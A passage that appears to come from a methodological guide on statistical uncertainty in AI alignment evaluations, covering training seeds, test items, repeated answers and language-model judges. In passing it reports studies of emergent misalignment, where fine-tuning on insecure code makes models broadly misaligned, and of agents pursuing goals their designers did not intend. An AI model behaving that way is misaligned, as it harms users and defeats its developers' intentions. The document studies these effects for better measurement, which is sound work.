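Some replies concern how researchers select the words they test. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, objected that experimenters often don't sample words at random. They match the words in the two conditions for length and familiarity, or they use every word in both conditions, with different people seeing it in each. Differences between words then largely cancel out, so a test that treats only people as random can be adequate. Raaijmakers (2003), in *A Further Look at the "Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, returned to the most common objections because researchers were still confused about the right analysis.

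This reply is correct about differences in item difficulty, but not about differences in how well an intervention works on each item. It also does not apply to a study with one training run per arm, because a run cannot be used in both arms the way a word can be used in both conditions.

Another objection is that a hand-picked set of stimuli isn't a random sample, so a formula for random samples doesn't apply. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* concedes that treating stimuli as fixed is sometimes right and sometimes debatable, but a restricted pool of stimuli also restricts the conclusions. The objection partly applies to prompts and judges in alignment studies. Five prompts by one author probably resemble each other more than prompts by five authors would, so the variance among them is at best a rough guide to the variance among prompts in general.

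The objection that words are not randomly sampled from a well-defined population barely applies to training seeds. A random number generator draws the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the population of possible seeds is well defined. The same is nearly true of datasets that a model generates from fixed instructions. Clark's argument therefore applies more strictly to training runs than to words.

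### Yarkoni's "generalizability crisis"

Yarkoni (2020), in *The Generalizability Crisis*, extended the criticism to most of psychology. Researchers usually state a hypothesis in words and test it with a statistical model. Yarkoni argues that the two should refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, but often they do not. Psychologists routinely treat participants as random but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean their conclusions to hold beyond the ones they used.

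If an alignment paper concludes that "training on revised answers makes models safer" but reports only an interval over test items for one checkpoint, it is making a claim about a method with evidence about a single model. Researchers can fix this mismatch by training more models or by narrowing the claim.

Lakens and colleagues (2022) reject Yarkoni's diagnosis in their commentary *There Is No Generalizability Crisis*. They argue that science already has two established ways to evaluate how far a finding generalizes. Under a falsificationist approach, a researcher proposes a broad claim and others try to refute it. Under a confirmationist approach, support accumulates as the claim succeeds in new settings. Neither requires the first study to sample everything the claim covers. They also argue that Yarkoni's alternative can't work, because nobody can list all the ways to measure a concept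 such as intelligence or memory, and the concept is more than the sum of those measurements.

The second point also applies to some alignment research. Nobody can define the universe of all tests of honesty, and a variance component for items describes only items like those in the benchmark. The point doesn't apply to training runs, for the reason given above.

The first point is a fair defence of bold claims, since a team may reasonably propose after one training run that its method works in general and invite others to check. But the team's interval measures only how well the method did in that run. A developer that must choose a training method before others have checked needs to know how uncertain the result is now, so the larger standard error is the relevant one.

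### When the developer deploys the tested checkpoint

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model once, tests it and deploys that same checkpoint. Users will never use the models that other seeds would have produced, so variation between training runs is irrelevant to whether this model is good enough. The developer should spend its budget on testing, because more test items make the estimate of this model's performance more precise.

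Prompts are fixed if the developer writes the standing instructions and always uses the tested version. If business customers write their own, prompts are random, and the standard error can't fall much below 5 points until the developer tests more prompts.

This reasoning no longer applies once the developer trains a new version of the model. The new version comes from a new run, often on new data, so the old test results are only a single observation of what the method can do. Those results also don't show that the intervention made the deployed model better than it would have been without it. The developer doesn't need to know that to decide whether to release the model, but does need to know it to decide whether to use the method again.

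### When the developer trains ten models and ships the best

Suppose instead that the developer trains ten models on one dataset, tests each on the same 400 items and ships the one with the lowest rate of bad answers. In the invented example, true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, and luck in the sampled answers adds a standard deviation of 2.25 points to each measured rate. If both are normally distributed, the best measured rate will be about 7.1 points lower than the method's average. Roughly 5.4 of those points are a real advantage of the chosen model, and the other 1.7 are luck that will disappear when the model answers new questions.

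The shipped model is a fixed checkpoint, as in the previous case, but the score used to select it is biased in its favour. Testing the selected model again on fresh items removes this bias.

Selecting the best run does more damage to comparisons between methods. If the treated arm reports the best of ten runs and the control arm has only one, an intervention that does nothing will appear to reduce bad answers by about 7 points on average. The published scores that Hagmann and colleagues re-examined were also the best of ten runs. A fair comparison gives both arms the same number of attempts. If each arm gets ten, the method under study is "train ten models and ship the best", and one repetition takes ten training runs. Its results vary less than those of single runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points instead of 4.

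### When one run in ten fails badly

A control model gives bad answers on 30% of items. With the intervention, nine training runs in ten produce a model with a 15% rate, and the tenth produces one with a 65% rate. The average is 20%, the same as for a method that produces a model with a 20% rate on every run.

The average is a reasonable summary if a developer will train many models and harm grows in proportion to the number of bad answers. But a developer that trains only one model has a one-in-ten chance of more than doubling the rate it wanted to reduce.

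The summary is still inadequate with the standard deviation added, which is 15 points here. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation would put a quarter of runs above the control model's 30%, but only about 1 in 700 at 65% or higher. Variance components describe the typical size of deviations, so a rare, severe failure needs a separate measure, such as the share of runs that exceed an agreed limit.

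Estimating that share takes many runs. If one in ten runs fails, three runs have a 27% chance of including a failure, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. If a researcher trains ten models and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

How much such a failure matters depends largely on whether the developer's tests would reveal it. If a model gives bad answers 65% of the time on the usual evaluation, the developer only has to do one more training run. A model that behaves like the other nine on that evaluation but differently elsewhere is much more dangerous.

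*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained many models of this second kind. They were small neural networks that learn by trial and error to move through a maze, so the evidence doesn't come from language models or involve an alignment intervention. Di Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained such agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend.

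Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze until one training run took about 40 GPU-minutes instead of 40 GPU-hours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the training seed and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. A capable agent reaches an object in about 4 steps, while an agent that moves at random takes about 96.

With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. With a green line, many of the same agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, and most agents in both groups remained capable. This is probably because the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and nothing in training favours one. This explanation is incomplete, because in a version with plain black backgrounds,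 an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for only 56% of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

An average preference across the agents in the green-line test would describe neither group. In the red-line test, most agents made the same choice, so a researcher who retrained several times and used only that test would have wrongly concluded that the seed hardly matters. The variance between runs depends on the test items, so it can be small on one benchmark and large on another.

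The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave them 11 pairs of objects. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The researchers warn that a finding about a model's behaviour may hold only for the checkpoint tested. They cite visible outliers among retrained language models as a sign that the problem may extend beyond mazes.

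The study is a limited guide to larger systems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the maze may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalizations. The seed also determined which mazes an agent trained on, so the results combine variation between training runs with something close to variation between datasets. They found the outliers by searching the results for anything unusual, so 1 in 512 isn't an estimate of how often a failure defined in advance would occur.

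If a failure did occur at that rate, ten training runs would have about a 2% chance of including one, and it would take roughly 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. No developer of large models can afford that. For failures this rare, it is more useful to take the model that will be deployed and test it in many different situations than to retrain it.

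## Items, repeated answers, prompt wording and judges

A researcher can write new items, collect several answers to each, reword a prompt or add a second judge without retraining any model. How much each change improves the estimate of an intervention's effect depends largely on which errors the two arms share.

### Several answers per item

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two parts of a score's variance that Miller had separated. Wang calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise and the variation between answers to the same question prediction noise. The measurements cover more than 100,000 pairs of models and many tests with right and wrong answers, such as coding and mathematics problems.

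Pairing the arms, or subtracting their scores item by item, removes much of the data noise but none of the prediction noise, because the two models' answers to a question are sampled independently. Only repeated answers can average out the prediction noise.

After pairing, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The SWE-bench comparison is closer to an intervention study, whose arms also start from the same base model.

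Wang's calculation for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, shows how much a researcher can gain. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would be significant at the 5% level for two models that each solve about half of the problems.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
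| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging reduce different kinds of noise, so either one alone helps much less than both together. The true difference must be about 1.4 times the figure in the last column for an 80% chance of reaching significance.

In the invented study described earlier, with 400 items, taking five answers per item instead of one would lower the item-only standard error from 3.8 points to 2.5. No number of answers per item could bring it below 2. Using the same 2,000 answers on 2,000 different items would lower it to 1.7. Repeated answers are worthwhile when good items are scarce, as with HumanEval or handwritten scenarios. They add little precision to a claim about the training method, since five answers per item would lower the full standard error only from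 9.4 to 9.0.

Messing estimated the average score of single models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and reached the apparently opposite conclusion that repeated answers brought negligible returns. Differences in difficulty between questions on the same subject made up 43% of the variance, the interaction between question and model 21%, and random variation between answers 20%. The differences in difficulty cancel when two models are compared. The interaction and the random variation are then about equally important, so repeated answers become useful.

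The balance between the two kinds of noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor substitute for averaging, and it also changes the average score being measured. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the typical balance may differ in tests of honesty or refusal.

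The check in *SHARD* relied on the standard deviation of five win rates, which is a very imprecise estimate. Wang shows that computing the variance among the answers to each question, then averaging over questions, is more precise. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five coin-flip answers to each, the first estimate has about 500 times the variance of the second, although both use the same data.

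### Refusals that change from one answer to the next

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much repeated answers varied on a typical alignment test. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance, so when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

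At a temperature of 1.0, the labels of the models' answers changed across five repetitions for 13% to 24% of requests. At 0, where a model should always choose the most probable next word, they still changed for 5% to 12%. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text all five times for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. Rounding differences in the graphics processors probably caused the variation in text. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five texts were identical.

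These figures describe individual requests, and averaging over requests removes much of the variation. At a temperature of 1.0, a single answer from Llama matched the majority label of five answers 90% of the time. If the mismatches are independent across requests, they would typically shift a refusal rate over 876 requests by about one percentage point, so one answer per request would clearly show a 10-point change from an intervention.

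Repeated answers matter more if the claim is that a model won't comply even when someone keeps asking. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request in which at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. In half of these, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average to get a harmful answer. A test with one answer per request can estimate the average compliance rate well and still miss many requests that the model sometimes fulfils.

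### Hand-picked items

The choice of items can change an effect by far more than sampling noise would. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then asked it unrelated questions. The best-known result comes from eight questions they chose afterwards because the answers were interesting, and about 20% of the answers to these were misaligned. On 48 questions they had preregistered, the figure was about 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Models trained on secure code did not show the misalignment, so the effect of the insecure code was roughly three times as large on the chosen questions.

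A standard error over the eight questions can't reveal this gap, because it assumes they are a random draw from the questions of interest. Selecting items by their results creates the same bias as selecting the best of ten training runs. The eight questions are good evidence that the misbehaviour exists, but the 48 give a better estimate of how common it is. The kind of question affects the result even without such selection. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the rate of misbehaviour rose by 13.4 points on their benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences and by 23.1 points on a test of deception.

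### Judges and the wording of their instructions

In one application of Messing's Total Evaluation Error framework, four models each answered 36 hazardous requests from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Messing dropped three answers, leaving 141 items, each a request paired with one fixed answer. Three language-model judges classified every item as safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 verdicts cost about $12. The study varied wording, temperature and repetition only for the judges, so it can't show how much the tested models' own answers would vary.

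The interaction between items and judges accounted for 43.9% of the variance in single verdicts. Random variation accounted for about 28%, differences between items for 18%, and wording and temperature for less than 5% each. The judges largely agreed on how many answers were unsafe but disagreed about which ones. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and most of the disagreement concerned a small number of borderline answers.

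Three judges are too few to show how much judges differ in general. On a subset of 24 items, the interaction accounted for 24% of the variance with the original three judges, 28% with three open-weight models and 61% with three leading closed models. Messing concludes that the disagreement does not come from weak judges making mistakes. Estimates of how much judges differ in overall strictness are even less certain. If strictness is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation with three judges runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it.

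Messing used the variance components to compare 360 designs by cost and standard error. The usual design has 141 items, one judge and one wording. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost of the usual design. For the same cost as the usual design, using fewer items and more judges would cut the standard error by 9%.

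#### Why more items can make an interval less reliable

A judge's strictness shifts the scores on all items together, as a training run can. Adding items therefore narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

In one of Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored judges, wordings and temperatures contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% with 2,000. Messing rescaled the variance components to make each omission visible, so these percentages illustrate the problem rather than estimate its typical size. On the real safety data, conventional intervals contained the average over all configurations 80% of the time, and corrected intervals 93%.

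This shortfall is more likely to come from differences in overall strictness between judges and between prompt wordings than from the interaction between items and judges, which is Messing's explanation. The interaction averages out as the number of items grows, and the spread of one judge's verdicts across items already reflects it. Differences in strictness can matter even if they make up little of the variance. With 94% of verdicts safe, a component that makes up 1% of the variance shifts the whole rate by about 2.4 points, more than the item-only standard error of 2.0 points for 141 items.

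A judge's strictness largely cancels when an intervention study compares its arms, so the judge matters mainly if the difference between the arms depends on which judge is used. Messing's analysis of the safety data doesn't include an interaction between the tested model and the judge, so it can't show whether that happens.

#### How the judge's instructions change a difference between models

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Six models each answered 400 requests once. The requests came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored all the answers under 12 versions of its instructions. The versions shared one definition of harm but varied in whether they called for a separate verdict on each claim in the answer and whether they described the judge as a safety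 expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording within a single combination changed it by as much as 20 points. GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 points overall. Subtracting one model's rate from the other's therefore removes little of the variation, as shown by these standard deviations calculated from Zhang's published rates.

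| Pair of models | Spread of each model's rate across wordings | Average difference | Spread of the difference | Range of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 | 8.8 and about 0.7 | 22 | 8.2 | 10.1 to 32.3 |
| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 6.1 and 4.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 to 12.0 |

A stricter wording probably turns borderline answers into harmful ones, so it affects models that give many borderline answers much more than those that give few. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 react similarly, and subtracting one model's rate of harmful answers from the other's removes more than half of the spread across wordings. Even so, an intervention that changed a model from behaving like GLM-5 to behaving like Kimi K2.5 would appear to reduce harmful answers by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the wording.

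These are differences between separately developed models, and the two arms of a fine-tuning study may well be more alike. If the arms varied by as much as the pairs in the table, the full standard error in the invented study would rise from 9.4 to between 9.8 and 12.5. Zhang had no human labels, so the results can't show which wording is most accurate.

Zhang's large swings and Messing's small share for wording conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang reports the range of a model's whole score, while Messing reports a share of the variance of single verdicts. Messing's wordings were also paraphrases by a language model, and Messing considers their variation a lower bound on what independent writers would produce. The results also depend on the items. In Zhang's data, the rate for copyright requests moved by almost 40 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Larsen found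 that copyright requests also produced by far the least stable refusals. A researcher uninterested in copyright could avoid much of both problems by leaving those items out.

The wording of the tested model's own prompt is a separate source of variance. On MMLU, Messing found that prompt wording accounted for 0.5% of the variance and the interaction between wording and model for 1.5%. That interaction makes the difference between two models vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points. This is about as large as the 5 points assumed in the invented study, but the estimate comes from a knowledge test with only three models and five wordings.

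### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Researchers often check a judge by having it score the same completions twice, but comparing its scores with a second judge's is a stricter test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores 94% of the time when it rated the same completions twice. Its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 completions was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

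*How many prompts, models, and runs?* illustrates the consequences with simulated ratings of language learners' messages. Agreement between repeated ratings from the same model and prompt was 0.91 to 0.94, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was 0.74 once models and prompts counted as sources of error. Adding four more ratings from the same configuration raised the coefficient to 0.78, while four ratings in total, from two models under two prompts each, gave 0.88. Because the variance components were chosen for the simulation, the example shows that high agreement between repeated ratings can coexist with large errors, but not how often this happens.

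In the simulation, the model judges also shared an error. They all rewarded longer messages more than the human raters did, and this bias did not show up in the generalizability coefficients or the usual measures of agreement with humans. Shared errors also occur in real data. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, 16 language models rated transcripts of school lessons, and their ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with those of human experts. Combining the models made their ratings even less consistent with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only about 15% of the error.

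Classroom teaching is far from the usual subject of alignment tests. Averaging over judges helps when their errors differ. On 50 answers about state institutions, Messing found that single configurations agreed with the majority of nine human raters 76% of the time on average, and a combination of judges and temperatures agreed 80% of the time. But averaging cannot correct an error that all the judges share, and a variance component for judges doesn't include such an error.

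### When a judge's errors cancel between the arms

Suppose that the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of the acceptable answers and misses a fraction m of the bad ones. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the measured rate is

f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p = f + (1 − f − m)p

If f and m are the same in both arms, subtraction removes the first f, and the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (1 − f − m). *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge that catches 90% of positive cases (m = 0.10) and clears 95% of negative ones (f = 0.05). The multiplier is 0.85, so a true effect of 10 points is measured as 8.5. Such a judge understates every effect by the same proportion, so the direction of each effect and the ranking of interventions stay the same.

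The errors no longer cancel if the intervention changes how easily the judge recognises a bad answer. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite answers in other styles. A storytelling style raised three safety judges' miss rates on harmful answers by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points, while a human annotator's labels hardly changed. Formatting answers as bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy.

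A shift of that size can produce an apparent effect when there is no real one. Suppose that 30% of answers are bad in both arms, and that the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. It misses 10% of bad answers in the control arm and 34% in the treated arm, where the answers have a different style. The measured rates are then 30.5% and 23.3%, so an intervention that changed only style would appear to reduce bad answers by 7 percentage points. The risk is greatest if the same judge also selected the training examples, because training then pushes answers towards the style that judge rates highly.

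*Style Over Substance* (2026) describes a way to check for this problem before the main study. The researchers add text around an unchanged answer, such as an opening sentence of refusal, and count how often the judge's verdict changes. They compare this rate with how often the verdict changes when the judge is asked about the original answer again. They report changes of tone separately from added sentences that alter what the message asserts, since a judge might reasonably respond to the latter.

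A judge can also have different error rates in the two arms without reacting to style. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that a new version of an AI agent may solve tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise. The bad behaviour that remains after an intervention could likewise be harder to recognise. Suppose 20% of the control arm's answers are blatantly bad and 10% are subtly bad, and the judge catches all of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones. If the intervention removes three quarters of the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones, the judge misses 13% of the bad answers in the control arm and 27% in the treated arm.

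In this example the measured effect is still correct, at 15 points, because the judge misses the same subtle answers in both arms. If a researcher measured the judge's miss rate in the control arm and used it to correct both arms, the effect would wrongly become 17.3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues more generally that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one model, because a correction may not fit both models equally well.

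Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured how judge errors distort a real comparison. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then received follow-up messages that ranged from neutral to insistent. The study therefore compared prompts to the same models, not trained models. An automatic scorer classified whether each reply made an unsupported claim. On a sample of 288 replies, its overall F1 score was 0.92 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). Its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of message, but with 48 replies per kind, these differences could be due to chance.

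Crayton then had a second language model label the replies to 300 combinations of model and question under four of the follow-up messages. By the automatic scorer's labels, a message that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. By the second model's labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The two estimates differed by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction, and one of them hardly changed. No humans labelled the replies, so the 7-point gap measures disagreement between two automatic methods, and the second may have its own errors.

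For one of those two comparisons, Crayton also tried to correct the automatic scores with error rates from the smaller sample. The corrected effect had an interval from −14.6 to 19.7 points, too wide to be useful. Relabelling the same 300 cases in both arms gave an interval from 2.1 to 11.8 points. Researchers who can collect a few hundred careful labels should therefore label matched answers from both arms and compute the effect directly from those labels.

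## Training seeds: does the result survive retraining?

More items, answers, prompts and judges give a better measurement of the same checkpoints, but they can't show whether a new training run would produce the same effect. The direct test is to retrain with a different seed. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this, and found that some effects hardly changed while others disappeared. In one experiment, some runs learned the behaviour perfectly and others didn't learn it at all.

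### What a seed controls

When researchers fine-tune a model with an adapter, the seed usually sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, adds the product of two small matrices to each weight matrix it modifies. One of the two starts with random values and the other with zeros, so their product is zero and every run starts out behaving exactly like the base model. The random matrix determines which changes the first training steps can make. The seed used for pretraining, the much longer training that produced the base model, is the same in every run.

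Small differences between runs grow because training computes each update from the model's current weights. Two runs that differ slightly after the first step make slightly different updates at the second, and so on for hundreds or thousands of steps. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in a network's starting weights produced networks that disagreed with each other as much as networks trained from different seeds. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

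Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its own answers receive, adds another way for runs to diverge. A model that happens to try a rewarded trick early will use it more often and so get more training on it.

### How far scores move between runs

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how reproducible this effect is. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained every combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Each checkpoint received 440 unsafe requests, and its harmfulness score was the share it fulfilled.

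Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so the direction of the effect was the same across seeds, but its size varied. The score varied most for Llama after four passes through Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds.

Part of that range is chance variation on individual requests. If the outcomes on different requests are independent, a rate near 78% over 440 requests has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five such rates would typically span less than 5 points. Chance alone would produce a 9-point range about 1% of the time. But this range was the widest of 20 conditions at the same temperature, and chance could produce at least one that wide in up to a fifth of such studies. The 9-point range is therefore weaker evidence of real differences between the models than the 1% figure suggests.

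Seeds matter more when the effect is small. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of the fine-tuned Llama models. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one model could have concluded the opposite.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports a larger effect of the seed, although its fine-tuning was not for alignment. The researchers trained models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks comparing datasets and training recipes by accuracy on Greek test questions. They then trained one configuration of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B three times, changing only the seed.

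| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than any measured effect of data or recipe, and it invalidated five conclusions already written down. The interval for sampling 1,000 questions was ±3.4 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs was larger, at 4.4 points.

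With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation of 4.4 points is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even the lower end is above the item standard error, so the finding that seeds matter here is fairly secure, but the estimate is too uncertain to use in another study. The interval also assumes a normal distribution, which is doubtful because two runs score about 76 and the third scores almost 8 points less.

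The low-scoring run often left out the final line that the scoring program searched for, so it had probably not lost much reasoning ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trace the swings in logic scores to a change in how readily a model answers "unknown". In one case, a new seed cut the model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on false and undecidable statements stayed the same.

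The behaviour the training targeted was much steadier. The base model never reasoned in Greek when given a Greek question, and all three fine-tuned models almost always did. The typical length of their reasoning also stayed between 132 and 152 words. The researchers point out that the share of Greek can't vary much because it is near its maximum, so the length is better evidence of stability. If alignment training behaves similarly, a single run may be enough to show that a model learned what its examples demonstrate, but not to show how the training affected everything else.

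### An effect that vanished on reseeding

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, describe an entry to a competition in which a model sees an image and three statements and must pick the one the image supports. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000, 2,348, 2,600 or 3,000 examples, always with seed 42. On 1,000 test items, the error rate fell from 4.9% with 2,000 examples to 3.9% with 2,348. The 95% interval for the change, computed over items, was −2.0 to −0.1 points. Because this interval excludes zero, a reader would normally conclude that the extra 348 examples helped.

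They then retrained at all four sizes with three new seeds, keeping the set of examples at each size the same.

| Training examples | Error rate with seed 42 | Average error rate with three new seeds | Standard deviation across the new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.97% | 0.12 |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.03% | 0.31 |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.07% | 0.31 |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.07% | 0.38 |

The benefit of more data disappeared on retraining. The original run with 2,000 examples had been unusually bad, which made every larger dataset look better. Three runs per size make a real improvement of a full point unlikely, though the researchers acknowledge that a small effect is still possible.

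A larger effect in the same study survived retraining. The best prompt without fine-tuning had an error rate of 6.2%, while models fine-tuned with new seeds averaged about 4% at every training size.

### The run as the unit of analysis

When a study has several runs per arm, the simplest sound analysis averages each run's scores into one number and treats those averages as the data. A study with two arms and five runs per arm then has ten observations, however many items each model answered. With so few runs, the standard deviation is poorly estimated, and the confidence interval has to be wider to allow for this. With three runs per arm, a standard 95% interval for the difference between arms extends 2.78 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96.

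The results in *DACE* pass this test easily. Its method trains a model to resist attacks from a second model that keeps learning new ones, and the paper compares it with MAGIC, an earlier method of the same type. Each method has three training runs on Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of 2,000 adversarial requests, the DACE models gave harmful answers to 6.2%, 6.8% and 7.6%, and the MAGIC models averaged 19.7%. The difference is 12.8 points, while the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 points for DACE and 1.55 for MAGIC. If each run counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the difference is about 10.1 to 15.6 points.

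Some differences in the same runs are too small to interpret. MAGIC was ahead by 0.03 points on a test of whether models comply with harmless requests and by 0.11 points on a test of instruction following. Both gaps are well within the variation between seeds, and the paper treats them as noise. One of the three MAGIC runs is the originally published one. Most of the paper's other comparisons use single runs.

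Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out an error that all the runs share. The judge in this comparison also supplied the rewards during DACE's training. When two other judges scored the answers, DACE still beat MAGIC, but its rate of harmful answers rose on some benchmarks where it had been near zero.

#### Twenty-five measurements from five runs

A study can include several training runs and still compute its interval from the wrong unit. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing unsafe images from the training data makes an image generator safer. They trained one model from scratch on about 8 million images, 1.2% of them unsafe according to an automatic classifier, and another on the same data without the unsafe images. Each model generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts, most of them chosen to elicit unsafe images. Filtering reduced the share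 of generated images that were unsafe from 20.6% to 16.6%.

They repeated the training with four more seeds per arm. Each of the ten models then generated the full set of images with five generation seeds, which set each image's random starting noise. This gave 25 rates per arm.

The reported 95% interval for the filtered arm is 16.7% to 18.8%. The 25 rates have a standard deviation of 2.68 points, and 1.96 × 2.68 / √25 = 1.05, which is half the width of that interval. The calculation therefore treats the rates as independent, but they come from only five models, and the five rates from an unusually safe model all tend to be low. The table shows each run's average and recomputes the intervals from the five averages.

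| Training seed | Filtered data | Unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| 137 | 14.5% | 21.6% |
| 314 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| 789 | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| 1331 | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Average | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| 95% interval from 25 rates | 16.7% to 18.8% | 21.5% to 22.1% |
| 95% interval from five runs | 15.2% to 20.2% | 21.6% to 22.0% |

Filtering produced an estimated reduction of 4.1 points. Treating all the rates as independent gives an interval from 3.0 to 5.2 points, while using runs as the unit gives 1.7 to 6.6. The wider interval still supports the conclusion that filtering helps, but it includes effects less than half as large as the estimate.

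In both arms, the five published rates for the first training seed are identical to the five for the first generation seed, in the same order. These are separate measurements, so the match is almost certainly a copying mistake. Leaving out both sets in each arm gives an effect of 3.8 points, with an interval from just under 1 to 6.7.

Friedrich and colleagues later retrained the models on different hardware with two seeds and tested them on 4,000 of the prompts. Reassuringly, the effect was 4.4 points with one seed and 4.1 with the other.

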